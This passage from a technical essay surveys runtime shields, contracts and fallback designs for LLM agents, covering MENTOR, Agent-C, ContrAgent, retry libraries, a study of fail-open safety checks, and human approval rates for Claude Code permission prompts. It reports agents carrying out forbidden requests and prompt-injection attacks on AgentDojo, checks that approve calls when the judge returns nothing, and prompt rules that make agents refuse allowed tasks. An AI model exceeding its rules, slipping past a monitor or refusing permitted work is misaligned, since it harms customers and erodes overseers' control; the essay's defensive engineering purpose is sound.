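| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The 100% figure follows from the proof, and an agent that only ever called `emit_error` would also break no ordering rule, so the right-hand column is more informative. Enforcement didn't reduce the number of tasks these agents completed, and the weakest agent completed about twice as many with it. On 17 retail tasks in which the customer wanted something forbidden, unguarded Sonnet carried out the harmful request 29% of the time, and no agent did so under Agent-C. The checks add time. On ordinary tasks, Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds per task with Agent-C and 333 without.

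### A failed assumption or a broken guarantee

Neither MENTOR nor Agent-C records whose fault a violation was. ContrAgent, the system that Xiao and colleagues built on assume-guarantee contracts, does. It compiles each contract into two automata, one for the assumption and one for the guarantee, and runs both alongside the agent. At any moment a contract has one of three values:

- IDLE: the assumption has failed beyond repair
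- FAIL: the assumption could still hold, but the guarantee is broken beyond repair
- ACTIVE: neither has happened

One example is a contract for refunds, which assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. It guarantees that no refund exceeds 42 dollars and that the customer gets a confirmation after each one.

| Event | Value of the contract |
|---|---|
| The agent refunds 40 dollars and sends the confirmation | ACTIVE |
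| The agent refunds 40 dollars and hasn't sent the confirmation yet | ACTIVE, but FAIL if the session ends now |
| The agent proposes a refund of 50 dollars | FAIL |
| The policy service returns invalid data | IDLE |

As in the basic theory, ContrAgent doesn't count a run with a broken assumption as the agent's failure. It does report the broken assumption, so an operator knows to repair the policy service instead of the agent.

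Before a tool runs, ContrAgent blocks a call that would lead to FAIL. It can also withhold incoming data that would lead to IDLE, so the agent never acts on it. A contract can also have ContrAgent replace a call with a safe alternative or pass it to a person. The agent receives a message that names the contract and, where possible, the call to make instead.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which is the benchmark that Anand and colleagues call AgentOrca. Some tasks there are allowed under the company's rules and some are forbidden. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages over seven areas of business were:

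| | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the rules in the prompt made the agent refuse too many allowed tasks, and more so as the number of rules grew. On tasks with ten or more rules, it completed only 18% of the allowed ones, compared with at least 77% with ContrAgent. With a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rules in the prompt prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent prevented 98%, because its verdicts don't depend on the agent, but the share of allowed tasks completed fell to 68%.

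The same automata can grade recorded runs. R-Judge is a collection of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 solved between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the area, but ContrAgent found that it broke a rule in at least one attempt at every such task. This was mostly due to one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks solved in all four attempts with no violations rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three areas.

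The results on AgentDojo, a benchmark where attackers hide instructions in tool results, need more caution. With GPT-4o as the agent, ContrAgent reduced successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%. But Xiao and colleagues replayed old recordings, so they couldn't observe what an agent would have tried after a block. They also took the contracts' lists of legitimate recipients and targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a company deploying an agent wouldn't have. A second version reduced successful attacks to 0.79%, but they tested it on the same attacks they had used to derive its contracts.

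### Does a permitted next call always exist?

The three newer systems test less than a reinforcement-learning shield, which always keeps a safe action available:

| | A call passes if | If only bad calls arrive | If the agent wants to stop with a duty open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENTOR | its tool isn't marked unsafe and its arguments are permitted | blocks each one and suggests another | refuses until a call limit, then lets it stop |
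| Agent-C | some continuation satisfies all the rules together | makes a harmless call that reports an error | ends the session with an error result |
| ContrAgent | it breaks no single contract beyond repair | blocks, substitutes or asks a person, as the contract says | reminds the agent, then records FAIL |

Suppose a shop has two rules for its agent. The agent's next call after charging a customer must ship the order, and the agent may not ship anything before checking the stock. The agent charges a customer for a kettle without having checked the stock.

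ContrAgent would allow the charge because it checks each contract separately, and each can still be satisfied by itself. After the charge, shipping breaks the second rule and any other call breaks the first, so the agent has taken the customer's money and has no permitted call left. Before a set of contracts goes into use, ContrAgent tests whether they can all hold together. These two pass because an agent could check the stock, charge and then ship. The test finds rules that contradict each other outright, but not dead ends partway through a run.

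Agent-C checks all the rules together. Its language can't express "the next call", so the first rule would become "after charging, ship at some point". We can make the second stricter by requiring a check that found the kettle in stock. Agent-C would also let the agent charge first, because its solver looks for just one future that satisfies the rules, and a later stock check might find a kettle. Under demonic choice, the rules would have to be satisfiable whatever the check found. If the kettle is sold out, the agent can't end the session in compliance.

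MENTOR builds a game in which the environment chooses the tool results. Applied strictly, such a game would forbid the charge until a stock check had found a kettle, because the check might otherwise return "sold out". But Anand and colleagues also describe a safe call as one after which a compliant run still exists, which is close to Agent-C's weaker condition. They could hardly apply the strict version to every duty, because some duties depend on results that no strategy can guarantee. An airline might reject every booking, for example, so a strict shield that required a confirmed one would find no safe call even at the start. MENTOR also checks arguments separately from the game, so the game can mark a tool as progressing even when none of its permitted arguments would work.

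The gap matters less for rules that only forbid things, such as the refund limits, because blocking or `emit_error` is always safe. It matters when a rule requires one action to follow another, because the first action has already happened by the time the second is due.

### Translating the rules and labelling events

As with LeanGuard, all of these guarantees cover only the formal rules. In the Safety Chip experiments, every run was safe when experts had verified the formulas, but when nobody had checked GPT-4's translation, only 84% of runs were safe in one group of tasks and 94% in another. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for household tasks, which missed about 29% of the dangerous cases.

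Newer models translate better, but the choice of model still matters. Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 64% of MANTRA's operations tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, and on 34% with rules written by a Claude Sonnet model. MENTOR's translation process stops when the formulas agree with the example runs, but language models produce both from the same manual, so both can contain the same misreading. Kamath and colleagues report a better result for one set of Agent-C rules and one agent. On the retail tasks, Qwen3-8B scored exactly the same with rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as with the handwritten set.

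Rules can also be missing. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs known to be unsafe, and their contracts caught about 75% of them. Almost none of the misses came from misreading an event, and they attribute the rest to gaps in the contracts, although the same kind of library had prevented 98% of forbidden tasks in the live test. A team can't measure such gaps with its own rules, so it needs examples that someone has judged independently.

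A shield with correct rules still gives wrong verdicts if its facts are wrong. MENTOR's labeller is a language model, and the shield treats its labels as facts. When Anand and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 as the labeller with open-weight models without special training, Qwen3's success on the patient tasks fell from 80% to between 2% and 7%. The change made little difference on retail tasks. With a 4-billion-parameter labeller trained on GPT-4.1's labels, success on the patient tasks was 68%, so the job doesn't need a large model. But if a traveller's message leads the labeller to record an ordinary trip as urgent, the shield will apply the rule for urgent trips.

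Agent-C and ContrAgent avoid this by reading facts from databases, tool results and fixed text patterns. But Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data while it runs, which would be false if two copies of the refund program worked on the same order. ContrAgent detects an attacker's email address if the agent copies it into a call, but it can lose track of information that the model has reworded.

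Like LeanGuard, the three systems do not check whether what the agent writes to the customer is true. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some succeeded entirely through the agent's written answer.

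## What do current systems do when the retries run out?

The pseudocode for the refund layer ended with a call to `fallback()` and left open what that function does. Each library has its own default, and some let the programmer choose. If the model never produces a valid reply, the surrounding program receives the following:

| Library and setting | What the program receives |
|---|---|
| Instructor | an exception that contains every failed attempt |
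| Pydantic AI | an exception |
| Guardrails AI, `REASK` | no validated output, a flag set to false, and the invalid reply in a separate field |
| Guardrails AI, `FIX` | the reply as rewritten by code |
| Guardrails AI, `FIX_REASK` | the rewritten reply if it passes, otherwise the same as `REASK` |
| Guardrails AI, `FILTER` | the data without the failing field |
| Guardrails AI, `REFRAIN` | an empty value |
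| Guardrails AI, `NOOP` | the rejected reply, unchanged |
| Guardrails AI, `EXCEPTION` | an exception |
| Guardrails AI, `CUSTOM` | whatever the programmer's own function returns |
| NeMo Guardrails, standard output check | a fixed refusal |
| DSPy, `BestOfN` and `Refine` | the reply with the highest score, even if it is below the threshold |

An *exception* is an error that interrupts a program until another part of it handles the error. If no part does, the program stops. In the refund program, an exception would keep the payment code from running, but the customer would get no message unless the programmer had written one for this case.

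Instructor's exception includes the error from each attempt and, where available, the raw reply. This helps with investigating the failure later, but it also gives the code that handles the exception access to the rejected replies. The `throw_error` setting, which is on by default, controls whether Instructor raises the exception. The documentation doesn't explain what the program receives when the setting is off.

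Pydantic AI raises the same exception whether the final answer or a single tool has used up its retries. If a refund agent kept sending invalid arguments to an optional delivery-tracking tool, the exception would end the whole run, even if the agent could have settled the complaint without that tool. According to Pydantic, a tool can avoid this by reporting an ordinary failure, which prompts the model to adapt and doesn't count toward the retry limit.

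If the programmer declares that the output may be empty, Pydantic AI accepts an empty reply instead of retrying. That suits an agent that finishes its work in a tool call and needs no final text. In the refund program, an empty reply would look the same as a decision to specify no amount.

Pydantic also uses the word "fallback" for switching to another model when a request fails, for example because a provider is down. If every model on the list fails, the program gets an exception, which the programmer still has to handle.

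Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* shows how much the output depends on the chosen action by applying most of the actions to one reply, "damn you!", which a validator rejects for its language. `FIX` deletes the swear word and returns "you!", `FILTER` and `REFRAIN` both return an empty response, and `NOOP` returns the original reply. Guardrails AI notes that some validators don't supply a corrected value, so `FIX` isn't always available.

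With `REASK`, the outcome depends on which field the program reads. If the reply is still invalid after the last retry, Guardrails AI leaves the validated output empty and keeps the invalid reply in a field called `reask`. The result object also has a field for the model's raw output, according to Guardrails AI's *Validation Outcome*. A payment program that read the raw field by mistake would get the 4,500-dollar amount that the validator had rejected.

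NeMo Guardrails' standard output check replaces a blocked answer with a prepared sentence, such as "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that," instead of asking the model again. The customer gets a reply, but code that expects a number can't use it.

When no attempt reaches the threshold, DSPy returns the highest-scoring one, which is easy to overlook because the result looks like a success. In the earlier summary example, the ideal length is 75 words and the threshold is 0.9. If three attempts produce summaries of 140, 120 and 100 words, they score 0.48, 0.64 and 0.80, so none passes and the program receives the 100-word summary. This is often what the programmer wants for a summary, but if the output were a refund, the program would receive an invalid amount.

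### Carrying on without a verified result

*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer explicitly designed to carry on after a failure. The layer extends SymbolicAI, a framework for combining language models with conventional code. It follows *design by contract*, in which a component's preconditions and postconditions correspond to the assumption and guarantee in an assume-guarantee contract. The programmer writes both as functions that return true or raise an error with a descriptive message.

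The layer checks the input and the output. If a check fails, it sends the model the error message and asks again, until it runs out of retries. It also keeps the messages from earlier attempts so that the model doesn't reintroduce an earlier error while fixing a new one.

The layer then runs the component's main method, `forward`, whether or not the checks passed. After a failure, this method can return the raw result or a safe default of the right type. Contract failures therefore never stop the system, which Leoveanu-Condrei describes as "merely degrading from verified to best-effort behavior".

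In the refund program, the payment code would accept either one as if it had passed, unless some code first checked whether validation had succeeded.

The layer also has an option to repair its inputs, which lets the model fill in or correct fields until they satisfy their conditions. That may be reasonable for an email address buried in a customer's message, but it would be dangerous for the order record, because that record sets the limit on the refund.

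Leoveanu-Condrei proposes measuring how often a component passes all its checks, from which the shop would learn how often it relies on best-effort results. Leoveanu-Condrei simplifies the calculation by multiplying the pass rates of groups of checks as if the groups were independent. If three groups each pass 90% of the time, this gives 73%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how often the groups fail in the same runs. It is therefore safer to count the runs that pass every check.

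### What 40 open-source agents check

A library's documentation doesn't show how programmers use it. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined the code of 40 popular open-source agents, including coding assistants, browser agents and personal assistants. They found 496 *call sites*, places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. Of the outputs, 48% determine what the program does next or run as code, and 73% of those are never seen by a person.

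A check that a programmer forgot leaves no trace in the code. Weng and colleagues therefore needed a separate account of what each call site ought to check. They had four language-model agents do the analysis, and limited what each could read:

1. One agent read the code around a call and described what the call has to achieve. It left out the existing prompts, checks and fallbacks.
2. Another read only that description, listed ways the call could go wrong, and proposed constraints to prevent them. A constraint counted only if some failure could happen without it, if it rejected no legitimate behaviour, and if the other constraints didn't already cover it.
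3. Another read only the code and listed the constraints that the code enforces.
4. The last agent compared the two lists.

For the refund call, the agent that never saw the code might propose "the amount doesn't exceed what the customer paid" and "an unreadable reply never leads to a payment", even if the shop's programmer hadn't thought of them. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the agents' work and corrected errors. They couldn't see the code either when they reviewed the descriptions and expected constraints.

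The comparison gave these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Call sites with code checks both before and after the call | 82% |
| Expected constraints that the code didn't fully meet | 63% |
| The same, for constraints on which replies to accept | 72% |
| Call sites that met every expected constraint | 5.3% |

Most of the unmet constraints were partly covered. The code enforced 39% of all expected constraints only for some values, conditions or paths, and omitted another 15%. The checks after a call also do more to keep the program running than to judge the reply. Weng and colleagues counted 557 constraints that extract or clean up a reply and 479 that handle errors or retry, but only 114 that compare a value with an allowed list or range. For example, one trading agent asks the model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains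 a tool call.

The 5.3% figure makes the results look worse than they are, because it counts only call sites that met all their constraints. If programs met each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, a site with four constraints would meet them all only 66% of the time. The median call site met a third of its constraints, which is a fairer summary but still a poor result.

The expected constraints also depend partly on judgment, since a language model proposed them and the people running the study reviewed them. The two main reviewers nearly always agreed, but they also accepted nearly everything, so much of that agreement could arise by chance. On whether the descriptions were free of implementation details, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.33. Because kappa can be low when almost all labels are the same, Weng and colleagues rely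 on a different measure, which gave 0.92. Other reviewers would probably have settled on somewhat different constraints, but that seems unlikely to close the gap between 82% and a third.

### Failures that count as approval

Weng and colleagues found code that fails open in 30 of the 40 programs. After an invalid reply, this code substitutes a default or passes the failure on as a normal result. They counted 146 such gaps. Fail-open handling also accounted for 57 (44%) of the 130 constraints where the code permitted exactly what the constraint forbids.

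One coding agent has an optional safety function that uses a model to check, before a tool runs, whether the proposed call complies with a security policy. The model has to answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the function returns "allow". Five of its six paths end in approval, and only a readable reply can block the call.

Two further guards downstream are set to fail closed if the safety check raises an error, but they never fire because the check turns every error into an ordinary approval before it reaches them. The guards cannot distinguish a call the model approved from one it never assessed, so adding more guards of the same kind would not help.

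Another program, which writes research articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No." Its code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic when the model replies with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer. The code has no separate case for unexpected replies, so approval became the fallback without anyone choosing it.

One browser agent's policy check denied a dangerous click in every test run, but the code that carried out the clicks never read the decision.

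### Fixing the faults

Weng and colleagues then checked which of the 1,697 gaps could cause real harm. Most couldn't, for example because nothing important used the affected values or because a later check caught the problem. In 290 cases, a bad reply could reach code that would act on it. Enforcing the missing constraint would have prevented or limited the harm in 114 of these cases.

These 114 gaps came from 60 underlying faults, and the researchers triggered 38 of them. Some occurred without an attacker. In one program, the model received an empty list of candidate tools and invented a tool name in all five runs. The program accepted the invented names because they existed in its full catalogue.

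The researchers wrote a code change of 1 to 366 lines for each of the 38 faults. Every change stopped the original attack or error, but only 23 fixed the fault completely. Many of the remaining 15 faults required either judging meaning, which simple pattern matching can't do, or a stronger barrier around the code that the model writes. When a fault never triggered, it was usually because the model refused to produce the harmful value or its provider's safety system blocked it. A program that relies on this protection could become vulnerable when it switches to another model.

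Only one of the 146 fail-open gaps was among the 114 gaps that the researchers traced to harm, so the fixes provide little evidence about fail-open handling. The researchers set aside features that are off by default, which probably excluded the optional safety check. Their results better support checking that the program offered the proposed action. Enforcing this check would have prevented or limited the harm in 23 of the 26 exploitable gaps where a program skipped it.

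### Asking a person

Some systems hand the decision to a person. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, tested this design on 580 scenarios from areas such as customer service, email and finance. Before each tool call runs, three checks look for wrong arguments, skipped tools that were required, and redundant or irrelevant calls. If any check fails, the agent gets feedback and may try again up to twice. If the last retry also fails, the system permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history of the conversation and the feedback.

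With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, 151 scenarios failed and 429 succeeded without the checks. With the checks, 30 of the 151 succeeded (19.9%) and only 2 of the 429 failed (0.5%). Replies vary from run to run, but that variation alone would probably have turned more successes into failures, so most of the gain seems to come from the checks. The checks also helped all six models more than safety instructions in the prompt did.

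Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, ran all three checks and graded the results, so it may have missed the same problems at each step. The grading was also automatic, so it doesn't show whether people could have resolved the alerts, as this fallback requires.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks a person in daily use. In its *auto mode*, a second model called the classifier reviews actions such as shell commands and blocks those it considers dangerous or beyond what the user requested. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the responses are:

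| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| The classifier blocks an action | Claude receives the reason and can try another way |
| It blocks 3 actions in a row, or 20 in total | auto mode pauses and the program asks the user |
| The same, in an automated run with nobody to ask | the action doesn't run, and Claude keeps working |
| The classifier's verdict is missing or unreadable | the action doesn't run |
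| The classifier is unavailable to review a helper agent's finished work | the report arrives with a note to verify the work |

Users can't change the two thresholds. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. The user can also open a list of denied actions and mark one for retry, but Anthropic notes that actions without a verdict don't appear there.

Claude Code and the optional safety check that Weng and colleagues describe both use a model to judge tool calls. When the model returns no verdict, Claude Code holds back the action, while the optional check lets it through. Claude Code does deliver a helper agent's report without a review, but adds a warning, because the helper's actions have already been reviewed one by one and the agent that receives the report can still check it.

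In an automated run, the agent may keep proposing actions that the classifier blocks, and the classifier may eventually let a dangerous one through.

### How reliable is the person?

A person may have information that the program lacks, such as whether a folder is still needed. But people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that people are careless.

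Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

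Fallback prompts result from commands that the classifier has blocked, so how people respond to those commands matters most. By our calculation from the published numbers, testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, or 85%. If users responded to fallback prompts in the same way, they would approve most of the dangerous actions they were shown.

Real users may do better than the testers, who had little to lose in a test environment and weren't told that a classifier had already blocked the command. Prompts are also rarer in auto mode, so users may read them more carefully. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do examine some requests. The experiment comes from the company that sells the product, and it didn't test prompts that follow repeated blocks.

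A similar choice arises when the refund program passes a complaint to a clerk. If the clerk's screen shows "Refund 60 dollars? Yes / No" among dozens of routine requests, the clerk will probably click "Yes". A screen that shows the complaint, the order record and the reason for each rejection gives the clerk information for judging the refund. Leaving the amount blank would make the clerk decide on a figure instead of approving the model's.

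## Which fallbacks keep the contract sound?

The refund layer must always give the payment code an amount within the shop's limits. Its contract is *sound* if this guarantee holds on every possible run that meets the contract's assumptions, including runs that end in the fallback. The contract makes no assumptions about the model, so the guarantee must hold even when the validator rejects every reply.

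### The worst-case proof

Let V(r) mean that the validator accepts a reply r, and let Q(r) mean that r meets the consumer's needs. Let f be the value the fallback returns. Let X(n) be the condition under which the layer, with n attempts left, is certain to return a value that satisfies Q.

With no attempts left, the layer returns f:

X(0) = Q(f)

With n + 1 attempts left, the layer calls the model. It returns an accepted reply, and after a rejected one it carries on with n attempts. Under demonic choice, this has to end well for every reply the model could give:

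X(n+1) = for every reply r: (if V(r), then Q(r)) and (if not V(r), then X(n))

Write A for the statement "every reply that passes V satisfies Q". The part of the formula about accepted replies is just A. The part about rejected replies requires X(n) as soon as a single reply can fail. So if the model can produce even one rejected reply,

X(n+1) = A and X(n)

X(1) is therefore "A and Q(f)". X(2) is "A and A and Q(f)", which is the same condition, and each later X(n) also reduces to it. So for any budget of at least one attempt, the layer is sound exactly when V implies Q and the fallback satisfies Q.

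A layer that allows 300 attempts needs as good a fallback as a layer that allows one, because retries only make the fallback run less often. If one complaint in a thousand uses up its attempts, a shop with 200,000 complaints runs the fallback about 200 times, and an unsound fallback can break the contract each time.

The proof requires that some reply can fail, since otherwise the fallback would never run. Constrained decoding comes close to preventing failures, but a provider can still cut a reply short or send nothing, and the layer has to count both as rejections.

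The result also restricts what we may put into Q. If Q includes "the shop owes this amount", A is false, because the validator accepts 45 dollars when the shop owes 20. No fallback can fix that. The layer can guarantee that an amount is within the limits, but we can describe its correctness within them only with an error rate.

The proof treats an attempt as something that leaves the world unchanged. Sekerinski, in *Exceptions for Dependability*, drops that simplification. He gives every statement two exits, success and failure, and writes {P} S {Q, R} when S, started in a state where P holds, ends either in success with Q or in failure with R. His theorem on repeated attempts, also under demonic choice, needs two facts:

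- {P} S {Q, R}: each attempt succeeds with Q or fails with R
- {R} T {P}: after a failure, a repair step T restores P

A loop of at most n attempts then either succeeds with Q true or reports failure with P still true. If a failed attempt changes nothing, T doesn't need to do anything.

### What a fallback has to satisfy

These proofs give six practical conditions.

1. **It works in every state the program can reach.** Q(f) must hold wherever the attempts might run out. A fallback that opens a case in the clerks' ticket system fails when that system is down, so the program should first save the case in its own database. The payment code should treat silence as "no payment".
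2. **Its result meets the consumer's assumptions.** If several pieces of code receive the result, it has to suit all of them.
3. **It doesn't rely on unchecked model output.** A fallback that searches the rejected text for a number is one more unvalidated reply.
4. **The program reaches it in bounded time.** As with any retry loop, this takes a finite budget and a time limit on each call.
5. **Rejected attempts have had no outside effect, or the layer has repaired it.** This is the job of Sekerinski's T. An attempt that emailed the customer before its amount failed validation breaks the condition.
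6. **It leaves the system where a fallback still exists.** The proof covers one call, and the next call needs a fallback too. The traveller stranded with 100 dollars shows what happens otherwise.

An attacker who can make the model fail can trigger the fallback at any time, so the shop needs a fallback it would accept even if it ran on every complaint.

Here is how nine possible fallbacks do in the refund program:

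| Fallback | Does it keep the contract sound? |
|---|---|
| Return the last rejected reply | no |
| Return a typed default, zero | for the payment code yes, for the code that writes to the customer no |
| Do nothing | yes, unless an earlier step has made a payment necessary |
| Return a declared failure | yes, if every consumer handles it |
| Try a looser schema | only if everything it accepts is within the limits, and with a further fallback |
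| Ask another model | only with an adequate validator and a further fallback |
| Ask a person | only with a check on the answer and a rule for when none comes |
| Run verified backup code | yes, if the proof covers every order |
| Undo earlier steps | only for steps that the program can undo, and it still has to return something |

Returning the last rejected reply would be sound only if every rejected reply satisfied Q. Accepted replies must satisfy Q too, so the model could then never return a bad reply, and the shop wouldn't need a validator.

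### Defaults that look like decisions

A fallback refund of 0 dollars is within the limits, so the payment code can handle it. But other code might put the same number into a letter that says "We have reviewed your complaint and decided to refund you 0 dollars." That code treats the number as a decision when nobody has made one. The type checker can't catch this error, because a zero that means "we owe nothing" has the same type as a zero that means "no answer".

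Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, found the same mistake in a textbook on the programming language Ada. When a square-root routine receives a negative number, its error handler prints a message and the routine returns to its caller as if it had succeeded.

Meyer's rule is that a routine which can't fulfil its contract must put its data back into a consistent state, then either try again or report failure to its caller. He calls the second option "organized panic". He allows a third response for false alarms, such as a signal that a window has changed size. His programming language, Eiffel, enforces the rule. According to Eiffel's *Exception Mechanism*, a routine that fails to fulfil its contract must cause an exception in its caller. In Meyer's example, a routine asks a user for a whole number and allows five attempts. After the fifth wrong entry it fails, and its caller must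 then follow the same rule.

A declared failure follows Meyer's rule. The layer now returns either an amount within the limits or a distinct result that means "no valid reply". This may look like cheating, since we have made Q(f) true by changing Q. The consumer pays for the change, because it must now handle both results:

```
result = get_refund(complaint, order)
if result is Amount:
    pay(order, result.value, key = complaint.id)
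if result is NoValidReply:
    save_for_clerk(complaint, order)
    tell_customer("A clerk will review your complaint.")
```

A fallback can also signal failure with a flag alongside the value. Eiffel's *I2E* shows a routine that tries to send a message up to 50 times and then sets a variable called `successful` to true or false. Sekerinski proves that this pattern is sound because, afterwards, either the flag is true and Q holds, or the flag is false and the handler's own condition holds. However, the caller can still ignore the flag. A separate type is safer in languages whose compiler rejects code that treats `NoValidReply` as a number. An exception is also safer than a flag, unless code catches it and turns it into an approval, as one of the coding agents in the field study did.

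### When doing nothing is unsafe

Doing nothing never violates the refund limits, but it can become unsafe once the program takes other steps. Suppose the program asks the customer to send back the cracked kettle and only then asks the model for a refund amount. If every reply fails validation, doing nothing leaves the customer without the kettle or the money. If the shop promises a refund within 14 days of a return, that promise is a safety property, and doing nothing violates it on day 15.

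The shop could put a fallback in place before it asks for the kettle, either by settling the amount or by recording a default refund within the limits. Ordinary code would pay the default on day 14 unless someone had decided otherwise.

Robots need this rule constantly, because a moving arm can't stop at once. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shield that works as follows:

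1. Take the next short step of the movement the learning agent wants.
2. Append a *failsafe trajectory*, a complete manoeuvre that brings the robot to a state where it can stay safely, such as a full stop.
3. Compute everywhere the robot could be during the combined movement, and everywhere the obstacles and people could be.
4. If these regions never overlap, carry out the one step and repeat.
5. If they might overlap, carry out the failsafe trajectory from the last successful check.

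The robot starts in a safe state and takes each step only with a stopping manoeuvre that the shield has already checked, so by induction it always has a safe manoeuvre available.

Emergency stops are slow and unpleasant for people nearby, so Thumm and colleagues try to avoid them. If the agent's action would probably trigger one, the program draws up to M random replacements and takes the first that passes a check. If none passes, it uses a neutral action, such as a command of all zeros. This is a retry layer with a limit on attempts and a typed default that has not passed the check. The default may still lead to an emergency stop, but it can't cause a collision, because the failsafe trajectory remains as a backup. A program can therefore use an unverified default if it has a sound fallback behind it.

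### Another schema, another model or a person

Software engineers have passed failed tasks to alternative components since the 1970s. In *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, Randell (1978) wanted systems to cope with leftover design errors as well as broken hardware. In his *recovery block*, a program saves its state, runs a preferred component and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the test fails, the program restores the saved state and runs the next component. If the last component fails, the block reports an error.

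Sekerinski works out how strong the acceptance test has to be. If we know that component i always establishes Qᵢ when it finishes normally, its test Aᵢ is adequate when

Qᵢ and Aᵢ together imply Q

For ordinary code, Qᵢ can establish most of Q. If we have proved that a routine never returns a negative number, for example, the test only has to check the upper limits. For a language model under demonic choice, we know nothing in advance, so Qᵢ is "true" and the test has to imply Q by itself, which is condition A from the worst-case proof.

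A looser schema is a recovery block with the same model and a weaker test. The shop can drop the length limit on `reason`, because the payment code never reads that field, but it can't drop the 100-dollar limit. A second model may well succeed where the first one failed, but in the proof its calls count only as more attempts. With either fallback, the new replies may also fail, so the list of alternatives must still end with one that can't fail.

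A clerk can find out what the model couldn't, for example by phoning the customer. Clerks sometimes mistype amounts, so the program should check their figures against the same limits as the model's, or against higher ones stated in the contract. A clerk may also be away, so the program needs a rule for complaints that nobody has answered by the deadline. Until an answer arrives, the rest of the program has to treat the complaint as a declared failure.

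Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, present a system that checks an agent's actions before they reach the outside world. It separates two cases that a retry layer might treat the same way. If evidence is missing, such as confirmation of an invoice amount, the system escalates so that a person or a trusted program can supply it. If a signature is invalid or a permission has expired, the system refuses the action. They also propose tying a person's approval to the exact action, so that a clerk's approval of 45 dollars can't authorise 450.

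### A backup controller

The *Simplex architecture* uses a fallback that we can trust without testing its output. Crenshaw (2008) traces the architecture to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* and says it is meant to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

In a simple example, a fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a few lines of code check the result. If the result is wrong, a slow but verified program sorts the original list. The user always gets a sorted list and usually gets it quickly.

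When the system controls a moving machine, the fallback has to take over before anything goes wrong. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) describes a design in which an unverified advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a provably safe baseline controller takes over when a violation is imminent. The designers have to identify a *recoverable region*, the states from which the baseline controller is guaranteed to keep the machine safe, and the switch must happen before the machine leaves it. This region plays the same role as a shield's safe set but is often smaller, because it depends on what one particular controller can do. A later variant accepts an unverified baseline controller and checks its plans while the system runs, much as Thumm's shield does.

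The refund program could have a backup controller of one line:

amount = min(5, what the shop may still refund on this order)

We can prove that this fallback stays within the limits for every order, provided the order record is right and the refundable remainder is never negative. It still doesn't decide the complaint, so the letter should call the payment an advance while a clerk reviews the case. It is also open to abuse, because the shop will receive many unreadable complaints once customers learn that each one earns five dollars. I expect that declaring a failure is better for most shops.

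A backup controller is useful when waiting is dangerous, as with the water tank, or when a simple rule gives a decent answer. For example, a program that sorts complaints by topic can fall back on the order in which they arrived.

### Undoing steps and repeating them

Recovery blocks and Sekerinski's rollback pattern both restore the original state after a failure. This is routine within one database, where an unfinished transaction leaves no trace, but often impossible outside it. Johnson, in *Software Design Techniques*, warns that recovery blocks become complicated when a failed module has had side effects, such as on the equipment it controls. Meyer thought that saving and restoring the whole state was impractical wherever efficiency matters, so Eiffel requires less. Before reporting failure, a routine must make its data consistent again, but it doesn't have to deliver its intended result.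 Before a retry, it must also restore the conditions it needs to start.

The simplest protection is to hold back outside actions until the whole reply has passed validation, so that rejecting a reply leaves nothing to undo. This doesn't help when an accepted action has an unknown outcome. Suppose the payment code sends 45 dollars and the connection drops before the bank answers. The customer may get 90 dollars if the program tries again, or if it falls back to "no payment" and a clerk then pays by hand.

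An *idempotency key* deals with this by identifying every attempt at one intended action with the same value. The receiving system records each key with its outcome, and when a key arrives again, it returns the recorded outcome without repeating the action. In CONTINUITY, every execution permit contains such a key and a single-use number. A retry gets a new number but keeps the key, so the receiving system returns the earlier result instead of making a second payment.

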